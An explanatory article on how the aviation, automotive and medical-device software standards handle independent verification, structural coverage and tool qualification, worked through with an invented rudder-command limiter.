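# Independent review and tool qualification in safety-critical software standards

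## How standards assure safety-critical software

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the programs that control an aircraft's rudder, a car's brakes or the dose from an infusion pump. Industry committees have written standards for how companies develop and check it. DO-178C covers airborne software. The American body RTCA publishes it jointly with its European counterpart EUROCAE, which calls the same text ED-12C. ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, and IEC 62304 covers the software in medical devices.

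Nobody can measure the safety of a finished program the way an engineer measures the strength of a bolt. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) pointed out in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that statistical methods for physical devices do not carry over to software, and that conclusions drawn from anything short of testing every possible input are risky. All three standards therefore regulate the development process. They require developers to write down what the software must do, check each product of development against the one it came from, and keep the records.

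The standards call this checking verification. People do part of it by reading, and tools do part of it by computation. The rules about who must check, and about when a tool's result can be accepted without a person checking it, apply to particular links in a chain of documents, so this section describes the chain first.

### One function, from requirement to machine code

Take an invented function that limits the command to a rudder actuator. The rudder can swing 30 degrees. Full travel is useful for checks on the ground, but at speed it could break the tail. The engineers responsible for the whole aircraft therefore write a system requirement: in flight, the actuator must not move the rudder more than 10 degrees. (The example deals with one direction only, to keep the code short.)

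Software engineers turn this into a high-level requirement, which describes what the software must do: "While the aircraft is in flight, the software shall limit the rudder command to 10 degrees." Someone then checks the high-level requirement against the system requirement. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs the safety argument that DO-178C leaves mostly implicit, and shows why this check matters. Software can satisfy its high-level requirements and still fail to do its job if those requirements don't accurately express what the system needs. If the engineer had written 12 degrees, every check after this one would have confirmed that the software limits the rudder command to 12 degrees.

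The low-level requirement comes next and is detailed enough for a programmer to write code from it without further information. The actuator takes whole numbers, at 500 units per degree, so 10 degrees is 5000. The requirement is: "Set the command equal to the request. If the aircraft is in flight and the request is greater than 5000, set the command to 5000."

At this stage the designer must also decide what should happen if the signal that reports "in flight" is missing, which no higher requirement specifies. If the designer decides to treat a missing signal as flight, that is a derived requirement, because it adds behaviour that no higher requirement calls for. DO-178C obliges the developer to pass such requirements to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. Their assessment lies outside DO-178C, and Holloway and Graydon stress how heavily the standard depends on it. In this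 case, the choice reduces the rudder travel available to a mechanic during a ground check, while the opposite choice could remove the protection in the air.

The programmer then writes the source code, here in the language Ada:

```
command := request;
if in_flight and request > 5000 then
   command := 5000;
end if;
```

At the higher grades of criticality, someone reads these lines to check them against the low-level requirement and the project's coding rules. A compiler then translates the source into object code, the instructions that the processor executes, which people don't usually read line by line. Engineers load the object code into the target computer and test it. They set the inputs, work out the correct output from the requirement, and compare it with the actual output. For example, a request of 15000 in flight should produce a command of 5000.

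Developers also record which item came from which, a practice called traceability. Each low-level requirement traces to a high-level one, each piece of code to a low-level requirement, and each test to the requirement it exercises. A reviewer can use these links to find requirements that nobody implemented or code that doesn't trace to any requirement.

### Review, analysis and test

The standards recognise three broad ways to verify an item. In a review, a person checks the item against stated criteria and records a judgement. An analysis examines the item in a repeatable way, often by using a tool to calculate a property such as the longest time the limiter could take to run. A test executes the code.

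Review and testing catch different mistakes. If the programmer types 500 instead of 5000 in the comparison, a pilot who asks for two degrees of rudder, a request of 1000, gets ten. A careful reader who compares the line of code with the low-level requirement will see the mistake, but a tester will see it only with the right input values. Hayhurst and colleagues work through nearly the same case, in which test values of −30000 and 30000 give the expected answers for a comparison with 5000 even when the programmer has written 500. They recommend testing three values, just below the limit, at it and just above it. For the limiter, a request of 4999 is enough to expose the fault, because the command comes out as 5000.

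A compiler error, by contrast, can be found only by testing the object code, because the source code is correct and a reader will find nothing wrong with it. When a requirement combines several conditions, as the limiter's does, NASA's software engineering handbook advises engineers to rewrite it without the combination if they can. If they can't, it recommends testing, with inspection or analysis only when testing is impossible.

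DO-178C contains little explanation of why these checks, taken together, are enough. For low-criticality software, for example, the high-level requirements must comply with the system requirements, be accurate and consistent, and trace to their source. Holloway and Graydon searched the standard and its supporting document for a reason why those properties suffice and found none, so their reconstruction of the argument simply asserts that they do. The rules rest more on the agreement of experienced engineers than on a stated theory, which makes it harder to judge whether a new way of working preserves whatever made the old one safe.

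### Structural coverage

DO-178C has two criteria for deciding when to stop testing. The first is that every requirement has test cases for both normal and abnormal inputs. The second is structural coverage, which is how much of the program's code these requirements-based tests exercise. Engineers usually measure it with a tool.

Coverage analysis is mainly used to find code that no requirement calls for. For example, a programmer might leave in a debugging line that sends the rudder to 30 degrees whenever the request equals 7777. No requirement mentions 7777, so almost certainly no test uses it, and the coverage tool will report that the line never ran. Somebody then has to ask why the line exists.

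DO-178C uses three measures, each stricter than the last, that rely on the terms "decision" and "condition". A decision is a whole true-or-false expression, such as `in_flight and request > 5000`. A condition is a part of a decision that contains no "and", "or" or "not". The conditions in this example are `in_flight` and `request > 5000`.

- Statement coverage: the tests execute every statement at least once.
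- Decision coverage: every decision comes out both true and false, and the tests use every point of entry and exit.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC): in addition, every condition takes both values, and the tests show that each condition can change the decision's outcome on its own.

Four tests of the limiter bring out the differences.

| Test | In flight? | Request | Expected command |
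|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 15000 | 5000 |
| 2 | no | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | no | 15000 | 15000 |
| 4 | yes | 100 | 100 |

Test 1 alone executes every statement, and tests 1 and 2 together achieve decision coverage. If the programmer writes "or" where the requirement has "and", tests 1 and 2 still pass, because both operators give the same result when the conditions are both true or both false. Tests 3 and 4 fail because the faulty code outputs 5000 each time. MC/DC requires tests 1, 3 and 4 because only the flight condition changes between tests 1 and 3, only the comparison changes between tests 1 and 4, and the outcome changes both times.

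In general, MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n inputs, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report a count of the logical expressions in five pieces of avionics equipment. About four fifths had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. For 36 inputs, MC/DC can take as few as 37 tests, while testing every combination takes about 69 billion, or almost 22 years at a hundred tests a second.

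It is easy to read too much into coverage, though. In the earlier example, where the programmer typed 500, tests 1, 3 and 4 all pass on the faulty code. The project would record complete MC/DC, the strictest coverage measure in the standard, for a limiter that turns a small rudder request into a large one.

When the tool reports a gap, a tester could reach the target by reading the code and writing a test that fits it. The guidance that Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce rejects this, because someone who starts from the code tends to take its actual output as the expected result. Working from the faulty limiter, that tester would see that a request of 1000 produces 5000, record 5000 as correct, and pass the code. Engineers must instead find out why the gap exists. A test or a requirement may be missing, or perhaps the code should be removed.

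Tests that cover all the source code may not cover all the object code, because one source statement can become several machine instructions. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests which execute every source statement of a logic-heavy program may reach 75% or less of the object code. For the most critical software, engineers must separately verify any compiler-generated instructions that they cannot trace directly to the source.

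### Grading by consequence

Each standard grades software by the harm it could cause, and the grade determines how much of this work is required.

| Standard | Grades, most demanding first | What decides the grade |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Software levels A, B, C, D, E | The worst effect of a failure on the aircraft: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or none |
| ISO 26262 | Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL) D, C, B, A; below them, ordinary quality management | How severe the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how well the driver could control it |
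| IEC 62304 | Software safety classes C, B, A | The harm still possible after safeguards outside the software: death or serious injury, lesser injury, or no unacceptable risk |

Level A is the top grade in aviation, while ASIL A and class A are the lowest lettered grades in their schemes. The grades also measure different things, so reversing the order of the letters does not make them equivalent. A car function that could kill may still receive a low ASIL if the dangerous situation is rare and drivers can usually recover from it.

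The medical scheme differs more. IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), the amendment that rewrote the classification rules, lets a manufacturer reclassify software after adding a safeguard outside it. If the limiter were in a surgical device, a mechanical stop that makes excess travel impossible could move the same code from class C to class A. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, notes that the safeguard must be outside the software system. A component that monitors another within the same system does not lower the system's class.

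In DO-178C, the software level determines, among other things, how closely anyone must look at the code. MC/DC is required only at level A, decision coverage at levels A and B, and statement coverage at levels A to C. Higher levels also have more objectives that someone other than the author must verify. Level E has no objectives. The main argument for level D, as Holloway and Graydon set it out, is that the high-level requirements properly refine the system requirements and that the object code satisfies the high-level requirements. Neither step depends on a person reading the source code. So the standard already accepts software in aircraft based on its requirements and tests, provided that a failure would have only minor effects.

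IEC 62304 similarly requires fewer documents for lower safety classes. For class A, according to the Johner Institute, manufacturers need to document little beyond requirements, system tests and release. Class B adds the architecture and more verification, and class C adds the detailed design. The institute sees little value in the savings and advises readers to work to class C throughout. It also warns that the US regulator's documentation levels do not correspond to the three classes. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a proposal to replace the classes with two levels, the lower corresponding to class A and the higher to B and C. The revision was still a committee draft in mid-2026, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs.

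### Legal standing

DO-178C gets its authority in the United States from an FAA advisory circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), numbered AC 20-115D, and is not itself law. The circular recognises DO-178C as an acceptable means of showing that airborne software complies with the airworthiness regulations, "but not the only means", so a company may propose another. A company that chooses to follow the circular must do so in all applicable respects and should satisfy every objective for its software level.

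EASA, the European regulator, takes nearly the same position in *AMC 20-115D* (2017), its counterpart to the American circular. An alternative to the standard must meet the underlying requirements, ensure an equivalent level of software safety and win the agency's approval for the particular product. Applicants can therefore use other methods, but they must prove equivalence, which is hard because the standard seldom explains why its own checks suffice.

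Applicants have more flexibility when working within DO-178C than when working outside it. An objective is a result that the applicant must show with evidence, such as that the source code complies with the low-level requirements. The standard also describes activities for reaching each objective, but applicants may plan different ones if the authority agrees. For this reason, Holloway and Graydon left activities almost entirely out of their reconstruction. Whether a tool can replace a human reader under DO-178C therefore depends on whether the tool's evidence satisfies the objective.

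ISO 26262 and IEC 62304 are consensus standards. They bind a company when a regulator or customer relies on them. Part 6 of ISO 26262, the automotive standard (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2018), covers software from safety requirements through unit verification to testing. ISO presents it as a framework for companies to build into their own development process. ISO confirmed that edition in 2024 and now lists it for revision.

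The foreword to IEC's *Medical device software* (2006), the standard numbered IEC 62304, describes IEC publications as recommendations for international use. Regulators give this standard more weight than "recommendations" suggests. The IMDRF (2015), a forum of medical-device regulators, recorded that the US Food and Drug Administration recognises it as a consensus standard. The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) encourages manufacturers to consider it. The standard's 2015 amendment was meant partly to help manufacturers with older software who had to show compliance with the standard to meet European directives.

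### Checking the output or trusting the tool

The engineers used at least two tools on the limiter, the compiler that produced the object code and the coverage tool that measured the tests. Either could produce wrong output, but the engineers treat them differently because of what happens to that output afterwards.

The compiler's output runs on the target computer, where tests exercise it. If the compiler mistranslates the comparison, a good test will fail, so the engineers do not have to trust the compiler very far. The coverage tool, by contrast, produces a figure in a report. If it wrongly counts the debugging line as executed, no later step is likely to reveal the mistake, so someone must either redo the measurement or have grounds for believing the tool. Hayhurst and colleagues describe a five-step method by which a certification authority can assess an MC/DC claim by hand, without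 a coverage tool, though few people would want to do this for a large program.

Under the rules on tools, developers can either check a tool's output or establish in advance that the tool can be trusted for a stated use and then leave its output unchecked. In aviation, the second option is called tool qualification and has five levels of rigour. ISO 26262 has a counterpart in its three tool confidence levels.

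The same tool can need qualification for one use and not for another. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of compilers that produce code that stops evaluating an expression as soon as the result is certain. In the limiter, the program would skip the comparison whenever the aircraft is on the ground. If engineers rely on this behaviour to simplify their coverage analysis, they are using it as evidence and may have to qualify that feature of the compiler as a verification tool.

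IEC 62304 is weak on independent review and tool qualification. Its clauses cover quality management, risk management, development, maintenance and problem resolution, but none is devoted to either subject. Device makers have to find most of their rules on both in the requirements for their quality systems.

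## Independent verification under DO-178C

Of the three standards, DO-178C has the most explicit rules about who may check what. Its glossary defines independence as a separation of responsibilities that ensures an objective evaluation. In verification, this means someone other than an item's developer checks it. The glossary adds that a tool may achieve the equivalent of human verification. In quality assurance, where staff check that a project follows its own plans, independence also includes the authority to get problems corrected.

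DO-248C, a companion volume to the standard, contains a discussion paper on this definition. *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a white paper from LDRA, which sells verification tools, summarises the discussion paper. The aim is to keep a single misinterpretation from affecting both an item and the check on it.

Suppose the designer had worded the limiter's derived requirement loosely, as "if the flight signal is missing, assume the safe condition." A programmer thinking of the mechanic takes this to mean that the aircraft is on the ground, and writes code that allows full rudder travel. If the same programmer writes the test, the expected command for a request of 15000 will be 15000, and the test will pass. A colleague thinking of the tail would expect 5000, and the test would fail. The failure wouldn't show who was right, but somebody would have to settle what the requirement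 means.

The rule can't guarantee this result. Two engineers who trained together might both think of the mechanic, and DO-178C requires only that they be different people, so they can work for the same company and report to the same manager. Because the definition refers to the developer of the item, two programmers can also review each other's code. *FTP1041* (2024), a note by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, interprets independence the same way in DO-330, the companion standard for tools.

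Independence in testing depends on who writes the test cases. According to LDRA, where independence is required, someone other than the programmer must write the tests based on low-level requirements. LDRA says the programmer may still write tests based on high-level requirements because several people usually work those out together.

### When a tool replaces the second person

The clause about tools is important to anyone who wants to automate review, and it dates back at least to DO-178B, published in 1992. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists the glossary terms that the committee added or changed when it revised DO-178B, and "independence" is not among them.

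The clause allows a check to count as independent even if no second person carried it out, but it gives no test for equivalence. LDRA interprets it broadly, arguing that properly qualified tools keep errors from propagating and so meet the requirement without separate staff. The company has an interest in that interpretation, and its argument conflates reliability with equivalence. Qualification shows that a tool does a stated job reliably, but not that the job is equivalent to what a second reader would have done.

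A tool that checks code against a coding standard gives the same result whoever runs it, so the programmer can run it. A tool that runs the programmer's own tests and compares the results with the programmer's own expected values may be just as reliable, but in the case of the missing signal it would report a pass, because the person who misread the requirement also supplied the expected value. Given the purpose set out in DO-248C, a tool can replace the second person only if its checks don't depend on the programmer's understanding of the requirement.

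### How many objectives need independence

| Software level | Objectives | With independence | Verification objectives among these | Quality-assurance objectives among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| B | 69 | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| C | 62 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 26 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Published counts of the Level C objectives differ slightly. *Making the Implicit Explicit*, an early paper by Holloway from the project that produced *Explicate '78*, gives 63. The later and more detailed account by Holloway and Graydon supports 62. They found that Level B, which has 69 objectives, adds seven to Level C: three about compatibility with the target computer, three about verifiability and one about decision coverage.

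The other discrepancy is larger. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, a page from another vendor of verification tools, gives 33, 21, 8 and 5 objectives with independence, which is three more at every level. The extra three are almost certainly the certification liaison objectives, which are to keep the authority informed, agree with it on how to show compliance, and supply the evidence. Holloway and Graydon found three such objectives, identical from Level D to Level A, and no other group in the standard has exactly three at every level. The lower figures are better because LDRA's list of the tables that contain independence requirements leaves out certification liaison, and it is hard to see what independence would mean for an objective such as reaching agreement with the authority.

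Of the 18 objectives in the table that need independence at Level B, Holloway and Graydon list 13 verification objectives that did not need it at Level C. The other five match the five quality-assurance objectives that already apply at Level C. Level D has two quality-assurance objectives, and they are the only objectives that need independence at that level.

At Level C, DO-178C allows programmers to review and test their own code, even though a failure of Level C software can significantly reduce safety margins or add significantly to the crew's workload. At Level D, nobody has to review source code. A company can set a stricter rule for itself, and if its approved plan requires someone other than the author to review the code, quality-assurance staff must check that this was done.

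### Which checks need a second person

The table lists the 13 verification objectives that need independence at both Levels A and B, and the 12 that need it only at Level A.

| Item | Independent at Levels A and B | Independent at Level A only |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements | Comply with system requirements; are accurate and consistent; use accurate algorithms | None |
| Low-level requirements and architecture | Low-level requirements comply with high-level ones; are accurate and consistent; use accurate algorithms | Architecture is compatible with high-level requirements; is consistent; keeps separate programs from disturbing one another |
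| Source code | Complies with low-level requirements | Complies with the architecture; is accurate and consistent |
| Parameter data | File is correct and complete; verification of the file is achieved | None |
| Object code | Complies with low-level requirements | Responds properly to abnormal inputs, judged by low-level requirements |
| The testing itself | Statement coverage; decision coverage; coverage of the data and control links between components | Test procedures are correct; test results are correct and discrepancies explained; tests cover high-level requirements; tests cover low-level requirements; MC/DC; verification of object code that engineers cannot trace to source |

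Parameter data are values, kept in a separate file, that change how the software behaves without changing the code. The limiter's value of 5000 might be in such a file so that the same program could serve two types of aircraft. One engineer would write the file and another would check the number. Under DO-248C's interpretation, an independent reviewer would then confirm that the second engineer had verified the file properly.

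Most of the objectives that need a second person require a judgement about meaning, such as whether two descriptions mean the same thing or whether an algorithm is correct. Conformance to standards and traceability are closer to bookkeeping and don't need a second person, even at Level A. Tests based on high-level requirements are an exception, because the programmer may write them at any level even though they come closest to checking whether the software does its job.

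### Checking the limiter's source code

DO-178C has six objectives for source code. Five apply at Levels A, B and C, and the sixth, verifiability, applies only at Levels A and B.

Compliance with the low-level requirements is the only one of the six that needs a second person at Level B. The reviewer compares the requirement with the code phrase by phrase. "Set the command equal to the request" matches the first line. The condition has both its parts, joined by "and"; the comparison is "greater than"; and the number is 5000 in both the requirement and the code. The reviewer then looks for code that no requirement calls for, such as the debugging line that reacts to a request of 7777. A requirement with no matching line in the code under review is easier to miss. Nothing in these four lines deals with a missing flight signal, so the reviewer has to find the part of the program that sets `in_flight`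 and check it there.

The code must also comply with the software architecture, the part of the design that defines the components, the data that pass between them and the order in which they run. The architecture might require one component to validate the flight signal and every other component to take the signal from it. If the limiter's code read the raw sensor instead, it could satisfy its low-level requirement and still violate the architecture.

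To assess verifiability, the reviewer considers whether a tester can exercise the code without altering it. The limiter is easy to test because a tester can set both inputs from outside. If the code calculated `in_flight` from a hardware clock the tester couldn't control, some of the tests in the previous section would be impossible to run.

Checking conformance to standards means comparing the code with the project's coding rules and justifying any deviation. Many projects' rules forbid bare numbers. The limiter fails under such a rule, because 5000 should be a named constant defined once. This objective is the easiest to automate. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes static analysis, in which a tool examines source code without running it, as an "automated inspection" that meets the objective.

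For traceability, the reviewer follows the recorded links between the low-level requirements and the code. A link shows only that somebody has connected the two, so the version of the limiter with 500 in the comparison would still trace to its requirement.

The accuracy and consistency objective covers faults that no requirement mentions, such as arithmetic overflow, variables read before they are set, and code that takes too long to run. Suppose the request is the sum of three inputs of up to 15000 each, and the computer stores that sum as a 16-bit number with a maximum of 32767. With overflow checks switched off, a sum of 45000 wraps round to −20536. That is not greater than 5000, so the limiter lets through a large command in the opposite direction. The four lines match their requirement word for word, and a reviewer who only compared the two would pass them. At Level A, someone other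 than the programmer has to look for such faults, while at Level B the programmer may do it.

The reviewer records the outcome in the Software Verification Results, a document that identifies the code version and shows whether each check passed. Faults go into problem reports. LDRA advises that where an objective requires independence, the applicant must also have evidence that the reviewer took no part in developing the item.

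The applicant later relies on these records, which DO-178C expects to be complete, consistent and unambiguous, among other qualities. Holloway and Graydon had to treat that expectation as an assumption, because no objective requires anyone to demonstrate all of those qualities. A signed checklist with no findings doesn't show whether the reviewer read the material carefully or only glanced at it.

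### Quality assurance and the authority's audits

The reviewer of the limiter's code checks whether the code is right, while quality-assurance staff check whether the project followed its plans. Quality-assurance staff don't need to know that the limit is 5000. They would check whether the reviewer used the checklist named in the plan, whether the reviewer was someone other than the programmer, and whether anyone reviewed the code again after the programmer changed it.

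At Level D, quality assurance has two objectives: to confirm that the project followed its approved plans, and to carry out a conformity review, a final check before delivery that the software and its records are complete. Level C adds three more: to confirm that the plans and standards are consistent, that the work complied with the standards, and that each stage met its entry and exit conditions.

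All of these need independence at every level where they apply, and independence here also includes the authority to get problems corrected. A second programmer who finds a fault in the limiter needs only to report it, but a quality-assurance engineer who finds that nobody reviewed the limiter must have the power to make someone review it, even if the delivery date slips. A Level C project may therefore have no independent reader of its code, but it must still have an independent person who checks that the authors' own reviews took place.

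The authority's audits don't count towards the 30 objectives. LDRA describes them as Stage of Involvement audits, in which the authority, or an engineer authorised by the FAA to act for it, examines the project at set points during development. The applicant remains responsible for the verification. Under EASA's guidance, it has to submit only a few documents, chiefly the certification plan, a software configuration index and a closing summary. The source code and review records normally stay with the applicant, where auditors can sample them. An auditor might trace the limiter from system requirement to test result, or might never look at it.

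### Correctness and confidence

Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but the number that require independence rises by twelve. In *Evaluating the Assessment of S/W Fault-Freeness*, Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini set the objectives beside the failure rates associated with each level, which fall a hundredfold from 10⁻⁷ at Level B to 10⁻⁹ at Level A. They ask how doing more work aimed at correctness could relate to a lower probability of failure.

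Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction offers part of an answer by dividing the case for the software into two arguments. The main argument is that the software is correct. The confidence argument gives reasons to believe that the evidence for the main argument is good enough. The main argument is the same at Levels A and B, so every difference between those levels is in the confidence argument.

MC/DC shows what they mean. The limiter may be perfectly correct even if nobody has measured its coverage, and measuring it doesn't make the code any better. What the measurement adds is a reason to trust the tests. Independence works in the same way: the four lines are the same whoever reads them, but a second reader's agreement is worth more than the author's. (A second reader who finds a mistake does of course change the software. The distinction applies to the evidence at the end, once the engineers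 have corrected everything they found.)

Holloway and Graydon also put the review of source code under confidence, together with everything else about low-level requirements. On this reading, the limiter is acceptable because its high-level requirement is right and the object code satisfies it. Reviewing the source code increases confidence that both are true. This placement was their own decision, not something they found in the standard. Their first version had low-level requirements in the main argument, and they moved them after further thought, with the agreement of several DO-178C experts.

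Holloway's earlier paper drew the boundary differently. It provisionally assigned 21 of the 71 Level A objectives to the main argument, 36 to confidence and 14 to background. For Level B the numbers were 20, 35 and 14, so he seems to have counted one of Level A's two additional objectives as bearing on correctness itself. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) made a similar division among the seven objectives for reviewing high-level requirements. He found that two directly support the claim that those requirements match the system requirements, and suggested that some of the other five strengthen confidence in that claim.

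None of this measures how much a second reader helps. Holloway and Graydon declined to attach figures to their arguments because they would have had to guess how effective each method is. The standard therefore gives no calculation to support the hundredfold step in the failure rate.

DO-248C states a purpose for independence, which is more explanation than most of DO-178C gets. It is much harder to find out why 13 verification objectives require independence at Level B and another 12 require it only at Level A. The committee that wrote DO-178C tried to produce a full rationale while its members were still meeting. According to Holloway and Graydon, the members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they agreed much less about why, and least about which objectives belonged at which level. Some of the disputes were intense.

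Holloway and Graydon suspect that this helps explain why applicants often complain that different assessors expect different things. Two assessors can agree that someone other than the programmer must compare the limiter's code with its requirement, but if one thinks the purpose is to catch typing errors and the other thinks it is to expose ambiguous requirements, they will probably disagree about whether a tool has achieved equivalence.

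## Tool qualification in aviation: DO-178C and DO-330

DO-178C sets out when a project may use a tool's result without anyone checking it. Section 12.2 explains how to decide whether a tool needs qualification and which of five levels of rigour applies, and DO-330 lists what the applicant must show at each level. EASA recognises the two documents together as an acceptable way to qualify tools. DO-178C gives no test, however, for when a tool's check is equivalent to a second reader's.

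Qualifying a tool means obtaining certification credit for it, so that the authority accepts the tool's result as evidence that an objective has been met. The standard's aim, as quoted by Holloway and Graydon, is that the tool should give at least as much confidence as the processes it eliminates, reduces or automates. DO-330 requires evidence about how people specified, built and tested the tool, but it doesn't require them to measure the confidence that the tool or the replaced processes give.

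### When a tool needs qualification

A tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. The FAA had already turned the nearly identical rule in DO-178B into three yes-or-no questions, which Kornecki (2007), in *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook*, reproduces:

- Can the tool insert an error into the airborne software, or fail to detect one that is already there?
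- Will its output go unverified?
- Does its output meet or replace one of the standard's objectives?

A tool needs qualification only if all three answers are yes. A bug in the text editor used to write the limiter could insert an error, such as dropping a zero from 5000. But a reviewer reads the resulting file and testers run the compiled program, so the second answer is no and the editor doesn't need qualification. For the coverage tool, all three answers are yes unless someone checks its figures by hand.

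Many teams run some of their tests on an emulator, a program that imitates the aircraft's processor on an ordinary workstation. Pothon (2013) summarises DO-330's advice on emulators in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*. The emulator needs no qualification unless the team wants its results to count towards the objective that the object code is compatible with the target computer. In that case, the team must show that the emulator and the real processor are equivalent for those tests, for example by running a representative set on both and comparing the results.

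### Why most compilers stay unqualified

The answer to the FAA's second question is also no for a compiler, because engineers test the object code. Kornecki calls compilers and similar tools translators and notes that the standard requires verification after each translation. A company therefore has no reason to spend a great deal on qualifying the translator when it can get the same result with less effort by checking the output. He adds that companies have used many development tools successfully on certified projects without qualifying them.

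Qualifying a compiler wouldn't save much work either. Engineers must test the object code against its high-level requirements at every level from D to A, so they would still run those tests with a qualified compiler. In the talk *Are You Qualified For This Position?*, Cofer (2015), an engineer at the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, concluded that a qualified compiler or code generator "does not buy you much." Qualification also takes a lot of work. For Level A software, the compiler would need evidence about its own requirements, design and source code, and vendors usually treat the translation algorithm as a trade secret. Kornecki thinks the attempt is "most likely doomed" unless the tool is in-house or the vendor discloses its design.

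Engineers who use an unqualified compiler still have duties under the standard. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) lists several that DO-178C added or clarified. Engineers must examine the compiler's warnings in detail and assess its known faults, which vendors publish as errata. DO-178C also withdrew an exemption in earlier guidance that let Level A teams skip tracing object code to the source if they measured coverage on the object code itself.

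These duties matter because tests reveal a compiler fault only if they exercise it. If the compiler mistranslates the limiter's comparison for requests between 20000 and 20100 and no test uses a value in that range, the fault will reach the aircraft.

### Three criteria and five levels

For a tool that needs qualification, DO-178C assigns a Tool Qualification Level (TQL) based on the software level and which of three criteria the tool meets. The levels range from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5, the least. Rapita Systems and Cofer both reproduce the matrix of software levels and criteria.

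| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2. The tool automates verification and could miss an error, and the project also uses its result to drop or reduce other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3. The tool could miss an error, and the project uses its result only for the check it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

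Three tools that a Level A project might use on the limiter show how the criteria work.

**A code generator.** Suppose the engineers draw the limiter as a diagram detailed enough to serve as its low-level requirements, and a generator turns the diagram into Ada. If a person reviews the Ada as though a colleague had written it, the generator needs no qualification. If nobody does, criterion 1 applies and the generator needs TQL-1, because a fault in it could put 500 in the aircraft where the diagram has 5000. (A code model whose output nobody verified would meet the same criterion.)

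In return, according to Pothon, the applicant can claim credit for all six source-code objectives, but engineers still have to work out the code's longest running time and memory use after each generation and confirm that the generator processed every input file. Qualification covers only the translation from diagram to code. If the diagram has the wrong limit, a qualified generator will reproduce it, so people still have to verify the diagram.

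A coding-standard checker looks for breaches of the project's coding rules, such as the bare number 5000 in the limiter. Its result counts only towards the objective that source code conforms to standards, so criterion 3 applies and the checker needs TQL-5. If it misses the bare number, the code is a little harder to maintain, but a reviewer comparing the code with its requirement may still notice the number.

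A proof tool tries to prove mathematically that the limiter's source code does what its low-level requirement says. If the project uses the proof only to replace a reviewer's comparison of the two, criterion 3 applies and TQL-5 is enough. If the project also uses the proof to justify dropping some of the tests based on low-level requirements, criterion 2 applies and the same tool needs TQL-4.

Criterion 2 also covers the use of a tool to justify reducing development work. For example, a project could use an analysis tool to prove that the limiter's 16-bit request can never overflow, and then leave out the code that would catch an overflow in flight. If the proof is wrong, nothing in the software will stop the limiter from letting a large reversed command through. EASA's guidance recommends that developers of Level A and B software consider keeping such protection, because static analysis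 alone may not be adequate.

Rapita Systems describes a third kind of case, in which a project tests a model thoroughly and does less verification of the generated code because its code generator is qualified. The tool that tests the model then falls under criterion 2.

### Removing a filter

Pothon explains the extra rigour of criterion 2 by describing verification as a series of filters, each of which catches some of the errors that got through the one before. Using a tool to drop an activity outside the tool's own job removes a filter. (Both of his guides print "criterion 3" or "criteria 3" at this point, but the passage explains why the level is higher, which is true only of criterion 2.)

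In the limiter, comparing the source code with its requirement is one filter, and the low-level tests are another. If the programmer typed 500 and the proof tool wrongly reported success, a low-level test with a request of 4999 would still expose the mistake. Without the low-level tests, only a test based on the high-level requirement could catch it, and only if that test happened to use the right value.

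Suppose, for illustration, that the comparison misses one fault in ten, the tests also miss one in ten, and the misses are unrelated. One fault in a hundred then gets past both. A tool that replaces only the comparison can miss one in ten without making the software worse, but a tool that replaces both must miss no more than one in a hundred. The matrix accounts for this difference only at Levels A and B, and only by one step, from TQL-5 to TQL-4. At Levels C and D, a project can drop the tests without any extra work on the tool.

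A high TQL also doesn't enable a tool to detect faults outside the scope of its analysis. The proof covers source code, while the tests run object code and so check the compiler as well. If the project drops the tests, it needs other evidence that the compiler translated the limiter correctly.

Not all practitioners found the criterion obvious. Cofer's slide adds the comment "WTF?" to a quoted explanation that the problem arises when confidence in one activity leads to relief from others that were not its direct purpose.

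According to Pothon, the committee did not intend to discourage such uses. A project that can't assemble the evidence for TQL-4 can qualify the tool at TQL-5 and claim the narrower credit. He also describes a way to move from the narrow use to the wide one, in which the project first uses the tool at TQL-5 and keeps all its other checks. If the records show over time that one of those checks never finds anything, the project can offer this history as part of the case for TQL-4 and propose to drop the check. The strength of this argument depends on how many real faults both the tool and the check were exposed to, because a check may find nothing either because it is redundant or because the programmers have not yet made the kind of mistake it catches.

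### The two categories these criteria replaced

DO-178B divided tools into two groups. A "development tool" could insert an error into the software, and the applicant had to qualify it against the same objectives as the software. A "verification tool" could only fail to detect an error, and it had to meet its operational requirements under normal conditions.

Pothon gives two reasons why the committee dropped these categories. One is that the names could mislead people about what a tool did. For example, a program that writes test procedures from test cases produces something new, as a development tool does, but its output does not become part of the airborne software. DO-178C places such a program under criterion 3.

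The other reason was that objectives written for airborne software often made little sense for tools. For example, if the limiter runs out of memory in flight, the aircraft may lose its rudder protection, but if a code generator runs out of memory, an engineer may only need to restart it. Applicants and authorities had to work out for themselves how to apply such objectives to tools, and they reached different answers.

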